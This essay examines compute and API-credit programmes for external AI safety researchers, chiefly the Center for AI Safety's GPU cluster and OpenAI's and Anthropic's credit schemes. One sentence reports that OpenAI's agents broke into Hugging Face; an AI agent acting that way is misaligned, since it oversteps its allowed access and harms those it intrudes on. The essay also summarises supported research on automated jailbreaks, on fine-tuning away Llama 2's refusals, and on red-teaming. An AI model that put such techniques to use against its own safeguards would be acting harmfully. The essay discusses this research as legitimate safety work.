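# Compute access programmes for external AI safety researchers and the research capacity they leave behind

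## Why external safety researchers lack compute and how it is given to them

AI safety researchers study how AI systems can fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Some work at the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models. External researchers work at universities or nonprofits, or independently. Most experimental work in the field needs compute, which is processing capacity for training or running AI models. It usually comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. The large AI companies have plenty of GPUs, while a university laboratory may have a handful and an independent researcher may have none.

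Companies, charities and governments have responded by giving researchers compute. Some offer access to a cluster of linked machines, some offer credits, and some include a compute budget in a grant or fellowship. The amount given is easy to state in dollars or machine time, but it is harder to establish whether any research capacity remains after the compute runs out. That depends partly on what the researcher needed the compute for.

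### What each kind of research needs

Querying a hosted model requires the least from a researcher because the company runs the model on its own machines. The researcher sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The company charges by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. A researcher can use an API to test whether a model will help with a dangerous request without needing their own GPU.

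The first requirement for running an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the trained parameters for download, is enough GPU memory to hold those parameters. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on one RTX 3090, a desktop GPU with 24 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes, which takes at least two A100s, data-centre GPUs with up to 80 gigabytes each. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an RTX 3090 at $1,300 and that of an A100 at $19,000.

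Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They record these numbers, or alter them and watch how the output changes. This often takes little more compute than an ordinary run, but it requires the weights or an interface to machines that hold them. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, takes more memory because the GPUs must also hold the quantities used to calculate each update. A safety researcher might fine-tune a hidden flaw into a model to test whether an auditing method finds it.

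Training from scratch takes far more compute. Pythia-1B, a small open language model with a billion parameters, took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long academic hardware would take to repeat this. They timed a few training steps under each of many efficiency settings, then extrapolated from the fastest setting to the full run. Four A100s would take 18 days. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, four A100s would take 170 days and four RTX 3090s nearly five years.

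*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide in 5,889 conference papers on foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks. Papers on training from scratch reported significantly more GPUs than papers on fine-tuning or running models, and the median paper used four GPUs. These figures describe AI research in general, and a safety project may fall anywhere in the range.

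### Depth of access

Researchers are constrained by what they may do with a model as well as by the supply of machines. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, outsiders send queries and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. White-box access opens the whole system, including activations, gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) and the ability to fine-tune.

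The developer of a closed model decides which level of access an outsider gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to a black-box API. Access can also be brief. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A larger API budget lets researchers run more queries but gives them no more access to a model's internals. Anyone with enough GPUs can inspect the internals of an open-weight model, so donated GPUs are especially useful for interpretability research. However, the findings may not carry over to the closed models that the leading companies sell.

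### GPU-hours, credits and prices

Clusters and cloud providers usually measure compute in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being the use of one GPU for one hour. The conversion from money is simple:

GPU-hours = budget / hourly price

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. In November 2026, the median on-demand price for GPUs released between 2020 and 2023, which include the A100 and H100, was $1.60 an hour. At that price, a $10,000 grant buys 6,250 GPU-hours, enough to run four GPUs continuously for 65 days. Repeating the Pythia-1B run on four A100s would take 1,728 GPU-hours and cost about $2,800 if nothing went wrong.

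In research projects, something usually goes wrong or the researcher changes the plan. Hao and colleagues compared the GPU counts in 140 papers with what the first authors told them in a survey, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated. Some explained that they had run experiments that were left out of the final version.

The price also varies considerably with the seller and the contract. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists prepaid H100 capacity from Amazon's cloud at $5.97 an hour. Akash Network, a seller of rented compute, cites figures from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis that put one-year contracts for the same GPU at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026.

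| Price basis | Dollars per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $10,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median on demand, GPUs of 2020–2023 | 1.60 | 6,250 | Sarı |
| One-year H100 contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | 4,255 | Akash Network |
| Median on demand, GPUs of 2024 and later | 5.45 | 1,835 | Sarı |
| Prepaid H100 capacity at Amazon | 5.97 | 1,675 | IntuitionLabs |

The amount of computing done in a GPU-hour also depends on the chip. Four H100s would finish the Pythia-1B run in 8 days, while four A100s would take 18, so a total in GPU-hours means little unless the donor names the chip.

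Donors often give credits instead of hours on a cluster. Cloud credits are a prepaid allowance for renting machines from one cloud provider, usually with an expiry date. API credits are a prepaid allowance for querying a company's hosted model. Cloud credits buy less computing time when rental prices rise, whereas a fixed allocation of cluster hours is unaffected. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the 2026 price rise to a surge in demand for AI services. At the contract prices above, $10,000 bought 28% fewer H100-hours in March than five months earlier.

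### How researchers measured the compute divide

The compute divide is the gap in computing resources between industry and academic AI research. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) looked for evidence of this divide in which institutions publish AI research. They gathered 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, ten of them AI conferences, between 2000 and 2019. They compared publication before and after 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a surprisingly large margin. They used the non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off, a technique known as generalised synthetic control. They treated the difference between this estimate and the actual count as the effect of deep learning.

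Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than the estimate, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The study's design gives fair grounds for thinking that deep learning widened the publishing gap between these groups. The evidence that compute was the reason is weaker, because Ahmed and Wahed counted papers and inferred the role of compute from topics in the papers' text. The firms' private datasets and their hiring of professors away from universities could also have contributed.

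*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset of about 650 notable models to study who produces large ones, defined as the top quarter by training compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories produced around 65% of these in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. At the 2021 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. The paper named money as one cause of the divide. Another was that large clusters need engineers to run them, and doctoral students working alone or in small teams seldom have any.

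The most recent measurement comes from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which extracted GPU models and counts from 13,921 papers at three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 and multiplied each count by the chip's peak speed. Papers with industry participation reported 84.8% more GPU capacity than others of the same year, venue and topic. This figure is not directly comparable with the fivefold gap of 2021, so it does not show that the divide has narrowed. Besiroglu and colleagues compared average hardware, which a few very large set-ups pull upward, while Chen and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the effect of such outliers, and covered a different set of conferences.

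Hao and colleagues found no strong link between GPU use and whether a paper came from academia or industry, which seems to contradict all this. Their method may explain part of the difference. They assigned each paper to its senior author's first institution, so a professor's paper that relied on a company's GPUs counts as academic. I think the distribution of GPU use matters more. The two newer studies both found that typical papers use modest hardware wherever they come from, and that the gap appears among those that use the most. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, a fifth of the papers accounted for 84% to 90% of all reported capacity each year.

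That top fifth drew only 27% to 32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in GPU capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile, and capacity explained less than 0.5% of the variation. These results are not enough to conclude that compute hardly matters, because projects abandoned for lack of GPUs produce no papers and so are missing from the data. Chen and colleagues also could not see compute used through an API, and only 38.5% of the papers gave both a GPU model and a count.

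In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what compute they could use. The typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud compute, and 66% rated their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and recruited through word of mouth and social media. All the respondents were academics, so the survey does not cover researchers without an institution. Public machines may not fill the gap for them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of the national computing resources between 2014 and 2023.

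### Seven ways of giving compute

Donors have tried several remedies, and the evidence on which of them work is thin. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which names unequal access to compute as a main driver of the wider divide in AI research and development, lists the lack of evidence on feasible solutions as a key gap. The main forms are these:

- A nonprofit can run a shared cluster and admit outside researchers, as the Center for AI Safety has done.
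- A vendor can hand out credits for its own service, as OpenAI and Anthropic have with API grants of $1,000.
- An operator can host open-weight models together with tools for inspecting them remotely, so that the researcher needs no GPU.
- A government can allot time on a public supercomputer.
- A funder can include compute in a research grant, beside money for salaries.
- A funder can give a laboratory the money to buy its own machines.
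- A fellowship can combine a compute budget with pay and a mentor for a fixed period.

These forms create different kinds of dependence. Credits expire, while a machine lasts but needs someone who can power, repair and use it. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), an analysis of how funding shapes AI in science, argues that subsidised API access widens participation but deepens reliance on the provider, and it favours open-weight models and regional compute instead. It also cautions that compute is not the only bottleneck, because industry co-authors seem to bring engineering know-how that money and hardware do not replace.

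### Five tests of lasting research capacity

Lasting research capacity means people, posts, equipment, maintained software and organisations that go on producing research after the first support ends. Five tests make the idea concrete:

1. Papers appeared: researchers published work that used the support.
2. The people stayed in the field: they still work on AI safety after the support has ended.
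3. Someone still maintains the equipment or software, and researchers can still use it.
4. Someone other than the first donor now pays.
5. An organisation outlived the first support and still carries out research.

Papers are the easiest of these to count, but the number of papers does not measure the others. An author list records where people worked when they published, and two years later the first author may be at a safety nonprofit or a bank. Code can stay online long after anyone last fixed it. Acknowledgements list who paid for the experiments, but a group that would close without its one donor can publish as steadily as a group with five. A few volunteers can also write a good paper together and then disband without leaving an organisation.

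Even as a measure of output, the count is incomplete because it doesn't account for what would have happened without the support. A professor with access to a local cluster might have written the same paper anyway. Allen and Taufer similarly criticise universities that treat grant income as a sign of research success, and ask whether schemes for less wealthy institutions build independent capacity or mainly turn them into partners in other people's projects.

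Answering that question for a compute programme requires staff lists, software update histories, and accounts that show who pays now. It also takes time. A fellowship that ended last spring may already have produced papers, but nobody can yet know whether its fellows will stay in the field.

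## The Center for AI Safety's shared GPU cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that researches AI safety and tries to bring more people into the field. In February 2023 it opened a GPU cluster that outside researchers could use for free, according to CAIS's *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter issue reviewing the year. Steven Basart, who led research and development at CAIS, explained why in *Center for AI Safety*, a customer story from WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software. He argued that few safety researchers have the money, space, power and technical skill to run a modern cluster, and that they would do better to share one than to each spend millions on their own.

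### The machines and the staff

CAIS runs the cluster on rented machines in Oracle's cloud. It has 256 A100 GPUs, eight in each of 32 servers, and each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. A fast network links the servers, so one job can use GPUs in several of them. A model with 70 billion parameters needs two of these GPUs, so one server could hold four copies.

CAIS also supplies engineers, which academic teams seldom have. Its *About us* page describes a cloud team that looks after the cluster for about 20 research laboratories. Users can ask for help in a Slack channel. CAIS staff also keep a shared store of popular open-weight models. They usually answer requests for new models within 24 hours and delete any that nobody has used for 60 days. The store matters because each user gets only 500 gigabytes of disk space by default, and three copies of a 140-gigabyte model would take up 420 gigabytes.

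One user of the cluster unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of data while training a model, Basart recalled, and many others kept their own copies of the same datasets. WEKA credits its software with cutting CAIS's cloud storage costs by 90%, and adds that storage quotas reduced them further. It also links the change to growth from about 30 users to more than 200, but the programme was new and still admitting laboratories, so the number of users would probably have risen anyway.

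### Getting a project approved

CAIS granted access to the cluster for specific projects. The researcher leading a project applied with a proposal and needed new approval for the next project. Project leaders could add up to four collaborators at first, and more if CAIS staff agreed.

Research on the cluster had to concern the safety of machine-learning systems. CAIS was especially keen on making language models resist deliberate attacks and on understanding what happens inside them. It excluded research that improves general capabilities, such as a model's reasoning or its accuracy on ordinary tasks, even if the added capability would make the model safer. CAIS could temporarily or permanently suspend anyone who used the cluster for something else.

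The line between safety and capability is hard to draw, as CAIS's own researchers later argued. CAIS's *AISN #45* (2024) summarises a paper in which they found that scores on most benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, closely track general capabilities. CAIS staff also seem to have read the scope fairly broadly. Of the eight supported papers that CAIS briefly summarises, two apply machine learning to computer security. One proposes ways to detect Android malware, and the other offers a dataset for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

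CAIS reviewed projects three times a year, in early February, June and October, dates it chose to fall just after the submission deadlines for the machine-learning conferences ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Each project received access for four or eight months, and its leader had to send a research update at each review to keep it. To stay longer, the leader applied for an extension, and CAIS considered both the proposal and what the team had already produced on the cluster. This system suited researchers who write conference papers, while a team that spent eight months building a tool would probably have had less to show when it applied for an extension.

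Students in training programmes and other early-career researchers typically got limited access, which meant they could use only certain machines.

### How the queue divided the GPUs

CAIS allocated GPUs through a queue and did not cap the number of GPUs or GPU-hours an approved project could use. SLURM, a common program for scheduling work on clusters, ran the queue. A user submits a job and states how many GPUs it needs. SLURM ranks the waiting jobs by their size, how long they have waited, and "fair share", which is computing centres' term for how much each group has used the cluster compared with other groups.

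Suppose one laboratory has kept 64 GPUs busy all week while another has used none. If both submit a job for eight GPUs at the same moment, the second laboratory's job goes first. The first laboratory's job gains priority as it waits, so it runs eventually. CAIS warned users that requesting more GPUs than a job needs would lower their group's priority faster.

A job could run for at most 48 hours unless CAIS staff agreed to schedule a longer one. The limit hardly affects someone who is fine-tuning a model or recording its activations, but it matters for training from scratch. Repeating the Pythia-1B run within 48 hours would take at least 36 A100s. Pythia-6.9B takes about 16,320 A100-hours, so training it within the limit would need 340 GPUs, more than the cluster has. A researcher could still train it by saving the model at intervals and resuming in a new job, but would have to queue again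 each time.

CAIS staff could also move an urgent job up the queue. Demand peaked in the weeks before a conference deadline, when many users most needed quick results. Staff cautioned that they might not be able to reprioritise jobs at those times and that the order might depend on the SLURM scheduler alone.

### How much compute a project could get

The cluster's theoretical capacity is easy to work out:

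GPU-hours a year = number of GPUs × 24 × 365

Running 256 GPUs for a full year provides about 2.24 million GPU-hours. CAIS reported 63 projects by November 2023, so the average project could have had at most about 35,600 GPU-hours in a year, equivalent to running four A100s continuously. An average share was therefore far more than the few days at a time that academics typically got. The cluster also let a researcher use 32 GPUs for a few weeks instead of four for months.

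The true average was lower, because the calculation assumes that every GPU was busy every hour, that the cluster had its full size all year, and that it opened in January rather than February. The average also doesn't show how evenly projects shared the hours. With no cap, a few large projects may have used most of them.

Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of the charity's 2023 tax filing, puts spending on the cluster that year at $2.8 million. Spread over 63 projects, that is about $44,000 each. The cost per GPU-hour was $1.25 if every GPU was always in use, or $2.08 if the GPUs were busy 60% of the time. A laboratory with an average share therefore received considerably more than the $1,000 in API credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered.

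### The papers and their authors

By November 2023 the cluster had about 200 users and had contributed to 32 papers, according to CAIS. A year later CAIS reported totals of about 350 researchers, 109 papers and more than 4,000 citations. It dated 77 of the papers to 2024, which is consistent with the earlier count of 32. Output more than doubled in the second year, as expected when projects take months to publish.

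These are CAIS's own figures, but outsiders could check the number of papers by searching for the standard acknowledgement that CAIS asks users to include. It is harder to tell how much each paper relied on the cluster, since a paper that used it for a single experiment counts the same as one that depended on it throughout.

CAIS lists these findings among the results of supported work:

- Attackers can automatically generate text that gets past the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other AI systems.
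- A language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn that B is A.
- Asking a model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie can reveal whether it lied.
- For a few hundred dollars, someone can fine-tune Meta's Llama 2 so that it refuses fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

The last of these complicates the case for a large cluster. A few hundred dollars buys a few hundred GPU-hours at late-2026 prices for this generation of chips, and many researchers could find that money elsewhere. The team will have needed more compute than the final run used, but perhaps not hundreds of GPUs. Its finding depended more on having open weights to fine-tune than on the size of the cluster.

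CAIS researchers also used the cluster, and their papers are little guide to what it did for outsiders. CAIS lists 53 pieces of supported work. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is an author of eight, and CAIS counts a ninth, on getting past guardrails, among its own research. CAIS staff therefore contributed to roughly 17% of the list, and several of those papers also had university authors. This is only an estimate, because the list covers less than half of the 109 papers, and some entries give just one professor's name and may be projects that had not yet produced a paper. Still, it suggests that most of the supported work came from outside CAIS.

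### What users said they would have lost

CAIS's most direct evidence that the cluster made a difference is a user survey, which it reported in its review of 2023. Of the laboratories that responded, 70% said they could not have done their project at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it significantly sped up their research.

The review does not give the number of laboratories that responded. If all of the 20 or so that CAIS mentions did, 70% would be 14 laboratories, and if only ten did, it would be seven. The tax filing, as Impala reproduces it, gives the same percentages for "researchers" instead of laboratories. That makes the survey sound larger than it probably was, because one laboratory can have a dozen researchers.

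There are other reasons to treat the survey with caution. The organisation asking the questions was giving respondents valuable computing time for free and decided whether to renew their access. Laboratories that had tried the cluster and stopped using it may not have answered. The wording was also easy to agree with, since a professor who would otherwise have run the same study on a smaller model could truthfully say that the project was impossible "in its current scope".

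The survey is decent evidence that users valued the cluster and felt short of compute, which fits what Khandelwal and colleagues heard from academics in general. It cannot show how much extra research the cluster made possible. A better test would compare the laboratories that were given access with similar ones that applied when the cluster was full, and count what each group later published.

### How access narrowed

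At first, any safety researcher could apply through an online form. CAIS later added that, because capacity was limited, the form was "primarily for professors", although others could still apply. The form now carries a notice that applications are closed. In 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds scientific research.

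That condition excluded independent researchers with no GPUs unless they had won a competitive grant. They had already been unlikely to get access under the professors-first policy. Researchers who did qualify used the cluster to supplement support they already had. The new rule applied to new applicants, so laboratories already on the cluster may have continued as before.

The most recent change is less certain. A copy of CAIS's description of the cluster on a third-party site, dated May 2026, gives its size as 80 GPUs and says that CAIS is taking no new external applications. If this is right, the cluster lost 69% of its capacity:

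| | 256 GPUs | 80 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours a year | 2,242,560 | 700,800 |
| Average for each of 63 projects | 35,596 | 11,124 |
| GPUs per project, running all year | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Shortest time for a run of 16,320 GPU-hours | 2.7 days | 8.5 days |

However, the GPU count may be out of date, because the output figures in that copy look older than its date. WEKA mentions an "initial 10-node cluster", and ten servers with eight GPUs each make exactly 80. The number could therefore describe the early cluster, although it could equally be what CAIS cut back to. CAIS's technical documentation still listed 256 GPUs in December 2025, but that may have been out of date too.

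CAIS's other statements from 2026 are inconclusive. In July, *Getting Started* told prospective users to have their project leader contact an administrator, which suggests that access was still possible, at least for groups CAIS already knew. In November, *Work overview* still offered researchers free access to the cluster without giving its size or any conditions. The restriction to Schmidt Sciences grantees is well documented, but the cut to 80 GPUs needs confirmation from CAIS.

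### Open Philanthropy's exit grant

The charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported CAIS in April 2023. That October, it recommended a further $1,866,559 for general support, which it expected to cover about a year of operations. It called this an "exit grant", meaning that it did not plan to keep funding CAIS.

Losing this funder was serious for CAIS. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles US tax filings, records $13.0 million in grants to CAIS between 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Open Philanthropy directed most of its giving, provided $9.2 million of that. These filings do not include gifts from individual donors, so Good Ventures' share of CAIS's total income may have been smaller.

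Open Philanthropy's exit may have led CAIS to restrict the cluster, but this is not established. The timing is consistent with it, since a year's funding from October 2023 would have run out in late 2024 and the restriction to Schmidt Sciences grantees was in place in 2025. However, Open Philanthropy's announcement does not mention the cluster. The exit grant was also only two-thirds of what the cluster cost in 2023, so it cannot have been meant to cover a full year of the cluster along with CAIS's other work, and CAIS must have had other funding.

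Other explanations fit the same dates. CAIS was already short of capacity when it began to favour professors, and its 350 users may have filled the machines. Its own researchers may have needed more of the GPUs, or a contract with Oracle may have ended. Accounts showing what CAIS spent on the cluster in 2024 and 2025, and who funded it, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What lasted

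The cluster has clearly supported plenty of papers, but it is harder to say whether its users stayed in AI safety, because CAIS's annual reviews report the number of users but not what they did later. Of the 16 professors CAIS names among those it supported, nine were assistant professors, who are usually still building their first laboratory. Compute may matter most at that stage. However, their universities already paid their salaries, and many of those universities were prominent, such as Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. The cluster therefore probably did little to narrow the gap that Ahmed and Wahed found between elite and lower-ranked universities.

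CAIS rented its GPUs, so users leave without any equipment. Buying 256 A100s at the $19,000 each that Khandelwal and colleagues quote would have cost about $4.9 million, or 21 months of the cluster's 2023 budget. Servers, networking, electricity and a building would have added a good deal to that. Others have used some of the research software. HarmBench, which CAIS staff helped to write, is a set of tests for whether attackers can make a model misbehave, and it is on the list of supported work. CAIS reports that the US and UK AI Safety Institutes relied on it when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

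CAIS has survived Open Philanthropy's departure. Its *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* lists a new technical paper from September 2026, nearly three years after the exit grant, so other donors must be paying for at least part of its work. But CAIS's survival does not show that the laboratories it provided with compute became more secure, and most of them belonged to universities that would have existed regardless.

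CAIS reported that a three-day workshop it ran in 2023 for 20 legal academics, researchers and policymakers led some of them to found a consortium of legal scholars interested in AI safety. It made no similar claim about the cluster.

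## API credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each offer researchers about $1,000 in API credits to spend on the company's own models, GPT and Claude respectively. This is much less than a place on the CAIS cluster provides, but researchers can apply for the credits directly. Each company is therefore supporting research that may expose faults in the products it sells.

### Who can apply and on what terms

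OpenAI revised its Researcher Access Program and reopened it in February 2025. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires applicants to be actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or to be a nonprofit that carries out research. Independent researchers therefore don't qualify, although OpenAI says it especially wants to help people with limited financial and institutional resources. The rule may be meant to prevent fraud, since OpenAI checks that both the applicant and the institution are genuine.

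Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) sets no such condition. Applicants describe their team and research topic on a form, so independent researchers can apply, but it is unclear how often they succeed. Neither company accepts applicants from countries where it doesn't offer its API.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers with an institution, and research nonprofits | No affiliation rule stated |
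| Subject | Alignment, misuse, fairness, effects on society and related topics | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Review | March, June, September and December | First Monday of each month |
| Usual award | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, rarely more |
| Expiry | 12 months | None stated |
| Further credits | New application | New or updated application |
| Models | Any public model | Standard public models |
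| Usage policy | Applies to safety testers | Applies to safety testers |

OpenAI does not extend or renew an award, but a researcher who needs more credits can apply again and describe their progress. Someone who moves to another university also has to apply again, because OpenAI won't transfer credits to a new account or institution.

Researchers can wait months for OpenAI's credits. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, credits arrive four to six weeks after the decision. A student who applies just after the March review would wait about three months for the next review, then another month or more for the credits. OpenAI seems to have been quicker in the past. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, put OpenAI's review time at four to six weeks.

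Anthropic's monthly review is faster, but the company receives thousands of applications a month. It replies only to successful applicants and doesn't explain rejections.

### What $1,000 buys

In September 2026, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 5.5 was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Input is the text that the researcher sends, and output is the text that the model writes. The cost of a test is:

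cost in dollars = (input tokens × 4 + output tokens × 20) / 1,000,000

Suppose a researcher asks 500 questions about long documents, with 20,000 tokens in and 2,000 out for each. The input comes to 10 million tokens and costs $40. The output comes to 1 million tokens and costs $20. One run therefore costs $60, and a $1,000 award pays for 16. The number of runs changes enormously with the kind of test:

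| Test | Tokens in, each | Tokens out, each | Cost of one run | Full runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 short questions | 500 | 300 | $4 | 250 |
| 500 questions on long documents | 20,000 | 2,000 | $60 | 16 |
| 100 agent tasks | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | $900 | 1 |

Agents are expensive because they work through a task in many steps, and the software that runs them typically sends the model the whole record so far at each step. If the record grows by 1,600 tokens a step, 50 steps require about 2 million input tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. Both companies have offered discounts on repeated input, so the bill could be considerably lower than it would be at list price.

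A single run of 100 tasks also gives only a rough estimate. If the model succeeds about half the time, the 95% margin of error is around ten percentage points either way. Comparing two models, or one model before and after a change in its instructions, would take two runs and cost $1,800 in total. The award is therefore generous for studying how a model answers short questions, but barely enough to start studying agents. The limit on agent research is awkward after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

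The companies have been more generous to other scientists. UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025) reports a maximum of $20,000 in API credits, enough for 22 runs of the agent test. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a year's access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription, or about $2,400 per person. OpenAI aimed that offer at mathematics and the sciences in general. Axios notes that it does not include model weights and training data, a central request from people who study AI itself.

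### The case for small grants

Anyone in a supported country can open and pay for an API account, so researchers need these grants only for the money. For a well-funded laboratory, $1,000 probably changes little. It matters more to someone with no budget for cloud compute, like most of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed.

Credits are also easy to use, because the recipient doesn't need to find a server, install a model or wait behind another laboratory's job. With $1,000, a newcomer can check whether an idea for a test works and then take the results to a larger funder. Credits also let researchers test the closed models that many people use, which they cannot run on donated GPUs.

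The programmes are cheap for the companies too. If Anthropic made 100 awards a month, the credits would have a face value of $1.2 million a year, less than half of what CAIS spent on its cluster in 2023. Answering the queries probably costs Anthropic less than it charges for them.

The companies choose who receives the credits, which is a more serious concern than the size of the awards. Harrington and Vermeulen, who interviewed external researchers and read company policies, warned that developers can favour work that suits their internal priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Anthropic's rules would allow this because the company may reject a proposal for any reason. This does not show that either company has rejected a project because the findings might embarrass it, and outsiders would need a list of awards and rejections to check.

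### What credits cannot buy

Credits pay only for black-box access, but OpenAI lists interpretability among its areas of interest. An interpretability researcher could use the credits for supporting work, such as having a GPT model describe patterns found in an open-weight model.

Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own API, and its credits do not cover the limited preview on Amazon's cloud. *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, part of the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, listed a public OpenAI service for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. It is unclear whether OpenAI's research credits pay for fine-tuning or which of its newest models allow it. In 2023, OpenAI also gave a few academics access to GPT-4 fine-tuning while it was still experimental.

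Recipients also do not get versions of the models without safeguards. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Researchers need a version without these protections to find out what a model could do if someone removed them. Anthropic excludes non-standard and unreleased models from its programme, and OpenAI's credits cover only public models.

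Hidden filters also make results harder to interpret, because when a request fails, the researcher may not know whether the model refused or a filter stopped it. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers disclosed too little about these filters, which can change quickly, so another team that repeats the test may in effect be testing a different system.

Some companies have allowed deeper access without a grant programme. The Future of Life Institute found no funding or mentoring for outside safety researchers at DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI, but at the time all three had published the weights of their frontier models.

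### The risk of losing an account

Safety researchers often try to make a model produce what its developer forbids, which is called red-teaming when the aim is to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Anthropic does not exempt grant recipients from its usage policy, and it acts when an organisation's prompts break the rules too often. OpenAI also holds recipients to its policies, but a researcher who thinks it has wrongly suspended their account can appeal through its help centre.

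Researchers risk having their accounts suspended, although the risk may be small. Harrington and Vermeulen cite an earlier study which found that OpenAI, Anthropic and two other developers had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. They add that enforcement rates seemed fairly low overall.

Anthropic offers two alternatives. Someone who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, and people who specialise in getting past safeguards can apply to a bug bounty programme. The exemption is least useful to newcomers, who are unlikely to know anyone at the company.

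Many researchers would prefer a safe harbour, a company's promise not to suspend or sue people who test its systems in good faith and report problems responsibly. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had explicit safe harbours for security research, such as finding a way into the company's computers. It was unclear whether any developer protected safety research in the same way, such as getting a model to give dangerous instructions.

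The legal risk is hard to judge. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to information do not break this law merely by using their access for an improper purpose. A researcher who types forbidden prompts into their own account has therefore arguably broken only the company's terms of service. When Harrington and Vermeulen wrote, no court had settled whether this reasoning covers AI testing, and they argued that the uncertainty discourages research. Independent researchers usually lack the legal advice that a university may be able to provide.

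Developers can reasonably object to a general exemption, because a safety tester and a criminal can send identical prompts. Anthropic also says it must keep a free, high-volume programme manageable. But Anthropic could limit an exemption to people whose applications it has approved, and developers have relaxed their rules under supervision before. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere supplied models for a public red-teaming event and did not ban participants for inappropriate prompts. The organisers used secure laptops and had a procedure for disclosing flaws. A remote researcher is harder to supervise, but the example suggests protecting approved testers is feasible.

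### Closer access for chosen evaluators

Both companies have given some outsiders much deeper access by other routes. The Future of Life Institute noted that by July 2025 Anthropic had given employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how selected organisations have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. Anthropic likewise gives only a few testing partners access to unreleased models.

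In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies promised to go further and admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) defines these as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training and speak to the staff who build it.

The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving the first employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators had narrower access, and those in its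 lowest tier needed permission to publish.

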